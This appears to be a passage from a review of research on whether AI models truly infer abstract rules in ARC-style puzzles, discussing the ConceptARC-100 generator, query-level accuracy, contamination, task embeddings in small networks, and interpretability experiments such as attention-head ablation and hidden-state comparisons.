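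Nobody has tested people on the five uses, so it is unclear how often someone who solves a puzzle would pass them all. Many people could not write the program, and some would misjudge one of five pairs through carelessness. Without human results to compare against, a model's failure to pass all five does not show that its understanding differs from a person's.

A researcher could repeat the failed tasks with the model's own correct program in the prompt. If the model then succeeded, it had probably inferred a different rule when it failed, or none at all. If it still accepted pairs that the program rejects, it would be having trouble applying the rule, and simpler grids would help show whether it was misreading the cells or losing track of the steps.

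## Repeated test inputs and internal representations

Another way to test whether a model has a rule is to have it apply the rule to many new queries. A solver with the complete rule should get every query right, apart from slips. ConceptARC has only three queries per puzzle, so Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, built a generator that produces new puzzles for the benchmark's 16 concepts and any number of queries. They also examined which puzzles the models represent internally in similar ways.

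### How the generator works

Each generated puzzle combines a layout, a selector and an action. The layout places objects in the input grid, the selector picks which ones to change, and the action changes them. For example, the layout might be a hollow yellow rectangle among red cells, the selector might pick the objects inside the rectangle, and the action might turn them green. That makes an "inside and outside" puzzle. A selector that picks objects above a reference object would make an "above and below" puzzle. Each concept limits which layouts, selectors and actions can be combined.

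The resulting dataset, ConceptARC-100, has 100 puzzles for each concept, or 1,600 in total. Each puzzle has three examples and ten queries. A research assistant checked whether each puzzle applied its rule consistently and whether the three examples determined that rule. The researchers corrected the 6.2% of puzzles that the assistant rejected. Another annotator then reviewed all 1,600 and rejected four, which the researchers also revised.

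The Bongard datasets have no published figure of this kind. The 6.2% probably understates how often such a generator makes errors at first, because the researchers had inspected its output and fixed problems during development.

### Solving one query or all ten

Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B answered 63.48% of queries correctly, the highest accuracy of the eight open models in the study. It solved at least one query for 93.21% of the puzzles but all ten for only 23.17%.

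If the model had the same 63.48% chance on every query and its errors were independent, it would solve all ten queries for about 1% of the puzzles (0.6348¹⁰) and at least one for nearly all of them. The actual figures are 23% and 93%, so its successes must be concentrated in some puzzles. The table shows two hypothetical explanations consistent with this. In the first, the model has the right rule for most puzzles but sometimes misapplies it. In the second, it always applies its rules correctly, but many of them work for only some of the queries.

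| | Independent slips | Partial rules |
|---|---|---|
| Easier puzzles | 35% of puzzles, with 96% of queries right | 23% of puzzles, with every query right |
| Harder puzzles | 58% of puzzles, with 51.5% of queries right | 70% of puzzles, with one to nine queries right (58% on average) |
| Puzzles with no query right | 7% | 7% |
| Overall accuracy | 63.5% | 63.6% |
| At least one query right | 93% | 93% |
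| All ten queries right | 23% | 23% |

At a slip rate of 4% per query, the chance of answering ten queries without a slip is only 66% (0.96¹⁰). The published totals therefore fit both accounts, and distinguishing between them requires the individual answers.

In one of the puzzles, the solver must turn a line green if another object encloses it. A model with only a partial rule might recolour enclosed lines only when they are horizontal. It would then fail on every query with an enclosed vertical line, leaving exactly those lines unchanged. A model that knows the full rule but makes occasional errors might miss a line in one run and recolour it in the next.

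Mondorf and colleagues ran every query three times, so their data could help distinguish the first account from a fixed partial rule. Under the first account, the three runs would all be right or all be wrong for only about 25% of queries in the harder puzzles (0.515³ + 0.485³), whereas with a fixed partial rule they would always agree.

A third explanation is that the model infers different rules in different responses, since it answered each query separately and had to work out the rule again. Asking the model to state its rule each time, as Beger and colleagues did with the original ConceptARC, would help detect such changes. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

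| Explanation | Which queries fail | What the wrong grids look like |
|---|---|---|
| The same partial rule every time | The same ones in every run, with a feature in common | What the partial rule would produce |
| A different rule each time | Different ones from run to run | What some other simple rule would produce |
| Slips in applying the right rule | Different ones from run to run, more often with large grids | Mostly right, with a few errors |

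The wrong grids matter as well as the reruns, because a very large grid could cause a slip in every run. Flawed puzzles are a less likely explanation for the failures. For 68.88% of the puzzles, at least one model solved each of the ten queries, which suggests that the puzzles didn't cause most of Qwen's failures. The other 31% could be flawed or just hard.

The errors that LeGris and colleagues collected from Qwen3.5-27B on ARC-AGI-1 suggest a mixture of slips and partial rules. Of the 806 wrong responses, 117 contained no valid grid and 73 were within two cells of the right answer. About 100 others matched a program that fitted some but not all of the examples, and about 20 matched one that fitted all of them. Together, these groups cover well under half of the errors. A slip can also change many cells, as when a model misreads the size of an object and then moves it to the wrong place.

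### Why scores were lower on the new puzzles

The eight models averaged 54.39% on the original ConceptARC and 31.18% on the newly written puzzles of ConceptARC-100. Two things could explain the lower score, separately or together: the models may have seen the original puzzles in training, as these have been public since 2023, and the new puzzles may be harder.

Mondorf and colleagues judge the new puzzles to be easier than the old ones, or at least no harder, so they say the drop in accuracy may be evidence of contamination. But they did not test people on the new puzzles, and the scores for individual concepts suggest that difficulty also contributed to the drop. Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy fell by only 2 percentage points on "complete shape" but by 58 on "count" and 59 on "same and different". All the old puzzles became public at the same time, so contamination alone does not readily explain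 such different drops.

The "count" puzzles also changed in form. The originals usually show the count as a separate bar, while the new ones draw it as a bar or stripe over the input grid. Another possible difference is that a person chose the original examples to convey each rule, whereas the generator samples its examples at random within certain limits.

The generator could help separate the two causes. Mondorf and colleagues used it to write programs for all the original ConceptARC puzzles and checked that the programs reproduce the published outputs. These programs could also generate new queries for the same rules. A much lower score on the new queries than on equally large and complex published ones would suggest memorised answers, but the comparison would not detect memorised rules.

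### A small network with more examples

Mondorf and colleagues also trained two small networks from scratch, so neither could have seen the original puzzles. One, Vision ARC (VARC), has 18 million parameters. It learns a separate list of numbers for each puzzle, called a task embedding, which the rest of the network uses to determine which rule to apply. The researchers trained it on the three examples from each of the 1,600 puzzles and tested it on the queries. It solved 17.59% of the queries, but solved all ten queries for only 2% of the puzzles.

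They suspected that three examples had left VARC with partial rules or shortcuts, so they generated 24 examples per puzzle and trained it again. Its accuracy on the same queries rose to 77.4%, and it solved all ten queries for 58.3% of the puzzles. If its errors had been independent and equally likely on every query, it would have solved all ten for only about 8% of the puzzles (0.774¹⁰).

Fewer accidental rules fit a larger set of examples. A feature that matches the right answer half the time by chance will match it in all of 3 examples one time in 8, but in all of 24 examples only one time in about 17 million. The result therefore fits the researchers' suspicion. But VARC was also trained on eight times as many outputs, which could have reduced its drawing errors. Training it on 24 examples from each of 200 puzzles would keep the total at the first experiment's 4,800 and show how much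 the extra examples per puzzle matter.

VARC's 77.4% is higher than Qwen's 63.48%, but the two did different tasks. Qwen had three examples in its prompt, while VARC trained repeatedly on 24. The larger models might also improve with 24 examples.

### Which puzzles look alike inside a model

A language model turns its input into lists of numbers called hidden states, which it updates layer by layer. Mondorf and colleagues recorded Qwen's hidden state at the end of the third example, when the input contained everything needed to infer the rule. They averaged the hidden states over eight sets of examples for each puzzle to reduce the influence of particular grids.

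They then compared puzzles in threes. Suppose puzzles A and B both recolour objects and puzzle C removes them. If the hidden state for A is closer to B's than to C's, the comparison counts as a success. A random arrangement would succeed 50% of the time.

In the early layers, representations of puzzles with similar layouts were closest together. In later layers, they separated most strongly by action. This separation peaked at 73.4% in layer 39, compared with 64.5% by concept, 62.5% by layout and 57.7% by selector in the same layer. Other models showed a similar shift from layout to action.

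Puzzles with the same action may simply look alike, for instance because they change a similar number of cells. To control for this, the researchers required B and C to have the same type of layout and similar grid sizes, colours and numbers of changed cells. Under the strictest matching, which kept only the most similar quarter of pairs, separation by action was still 71.6%. Visual measurements of the grids, without the model, reached only about 60%.

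The control makes it unlikely that these visual properties explain the result, but it could miss others. For example, one of the actions colours objects in a checkerboard pattern, which the measurements do not record. If the hidden states encoded this pattern from the example outputs, the puzzles with this action would group together even if the model had not worked out which objects to colour.

The low figure for selectors is interesting because a model that has found the action ("turn objects green") but not the selector ("inside the rectangle") has only part of the rule. LeGris and colleagues found that about 64% of the Qwen errors they could reproduce involved the right kind of operation with the wrong feature or value, on puzzles that people also sometimes got wrong. The two findings are consistent, but separation measures only which differences are largest, so the hidden state could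 still contain the selector in a form that has little effect on overall distance.

### Why structure does not prove use

A model can contain information that has no effect on its answer. Qwen's hidden state at the end of the third example is one of many hidden states, and later steps can attend directly to the examples. Mondorf and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

The original version of VARC retrains both the embedding and the rest of the network on the examples of each new puzzle. In *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks*, Deliège, Beger and colleagues (2026) found that fixing the embedding at random numbers or zeros reduced accuracy only slightly, because the rest of the network could learn the puzzle without it.

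They then did the reverse, keeping the network fixed and training only the embedding, which makes up less than 0.01% of the parameters. This solved 13.0% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation tasks on the first attempt, compared with 49.5% after they also trained the rest of the network. Since only the embedding changed in the first step, solving those 13.0% must have depended on it.

The Tiny Recursive Model, another small network, depends completely on its embedding of each puzzle's identifier. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025), replacing the identifier with a blank or random one lowered accuracy from 40% to 0%. The network receives only the query grid and this embedding, so removing the right identifier removes all information about the rule, much as hiding the support set would. The result shows that the query grids alone are not enough to find the answers, but it does not show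 whether the embedding contains the intended rule or a shortcut.

Even a well-organised embedding may be of limited use. Deliège and colleagues trained VARC on puzzles that move a single cell by up to five cells in each direction, and the embeddings formed an almost regular grid that matched the moves. But when the training puzzles included moves of one and three cells to the right but not four, the researchers could not find an embedding that produced a move of four. They suspect that the rest of the network had never learned to make that move.

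### Changing what is inside the model

To show that a model uses a representation, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the model's answer changes as predicted. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) did this in *Matching Object or Relation?* with a visual task from developmental psychology. Two sample images share a made-up name, and the model chooses which of two other images the name also fits. One option repeats the samples' relation, such as small-large-small, with new objects. The other reuses objects from the samples but breaks the relation. Every item is therefore a conflict item, in which matching by relation and matching by appearance lead to different answers.

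The images initially contained an artefact. The objects in each sample and in the relational option all had the same shape, while the other option mixed shapes, so a model could have chosen an option by whether its shapes matched. Removing this difference changed the results of the six retested models by less than 2 percentage points.

The researchers then looked for the parts of Google's Gemma-4-26B that affect its choice, concentrating on attention heads, which carry information from one position in the input to another. They ran the same item twice, with the relational option first as image A and then as image B, and copied one head's output from the second run into the first. If this made the model less likely to choose A, the head had helped to produce the relational answer. A few heads accounted for most of the effect. The table shows how often, in per cent, the model chose the relational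 option when the researchers set the strongest of these heads to zero.

| Heads set to zero | Direct answer | Answer after written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| The strongest | 86.7 | 100.0 |
| The three strongest | 50.0 | 100.0 |

The direct answers show that the model normally needs these heads, but not that the heads represent the relation. The two runs differed in which letter was correct, so the heads may carry the choice of "A" or "B" after other parts of the model have compared the images. The fall to 50% fits this explanation, because each item appears in both orders and a model that always answered "A" would score exactly 50%. If relation and appearance compete, as Minegishi and colleagues describe, removing the relation should make the model choose the other option and score well below 50%.

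A second experiment suggests that the heads have a broader role. The researchers set the same three heads to zero while Gemma solved ARC-AGI-1 puzzles from images, which have no answer letters to choose between. This reduced the share of correct cells more than removing three random heads did, and a larger Gemma model gave the same result with its own strongest heads. But the random heads came from the whole network, while two of the three chosen heads in the smaller model are in one of its last layers. Late layers may matter more for writing any answer, so random heads from the same layers would be a fairer comparison.

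Adding a representation usefully complements removing one. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) identified the ten attention heads that most affected a model's answers about a visual relation, averaged their activity over prompts with examples, and inserted the average into the model when it had no examples. The model's accuracy rose well above its usual level without examples, so the average contained information about the relation that the model could use. The model may still rely on other information when it has examples.

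Mondorf and colleagues suggest a similar experiment for their puzzles, in which researchers would shift a hidden state towards the group for another action. Because a generator produces the puzzles, researchers could predict exactly which grid the model should output. For example, two puzzles could share a layout and selector, but one turns the objects inside a rectangle green and the other removes them. A researcher could give Qwen the first puzzle and replace its hidden state with the one from the second. If Qwen then removed the objects inside the rectangle and left everything else alone, that would be strong evidence that it uses the representation of the action. A garbled grid would show only that the replacement had disrupted the model.

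Swapping the selector in the same way would test the other half of the rule. As a control, the researcher could insert the hidden state from another recolouring puzzle with the same selector and colour, which should leave the output unchanged. The researcher might have to replace hidden states at several positions, since Qwen could otherwise recover the original rule from the examples.

Written reasoning could also hide the effect. Gemma chose the relational option every time after reasoning, even without its three strongest heads, so it must have had another way to reach the answer. Qwen also reasoned in writing before answering the ConceptARC-100 queries, but the hidden states came from before it started reasoning. The experiment would therefore need to compare direct answers with answers given after reasoning. If the swap changed only the direct answers, the representation would not explain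 Qwen's score on the benchmark.
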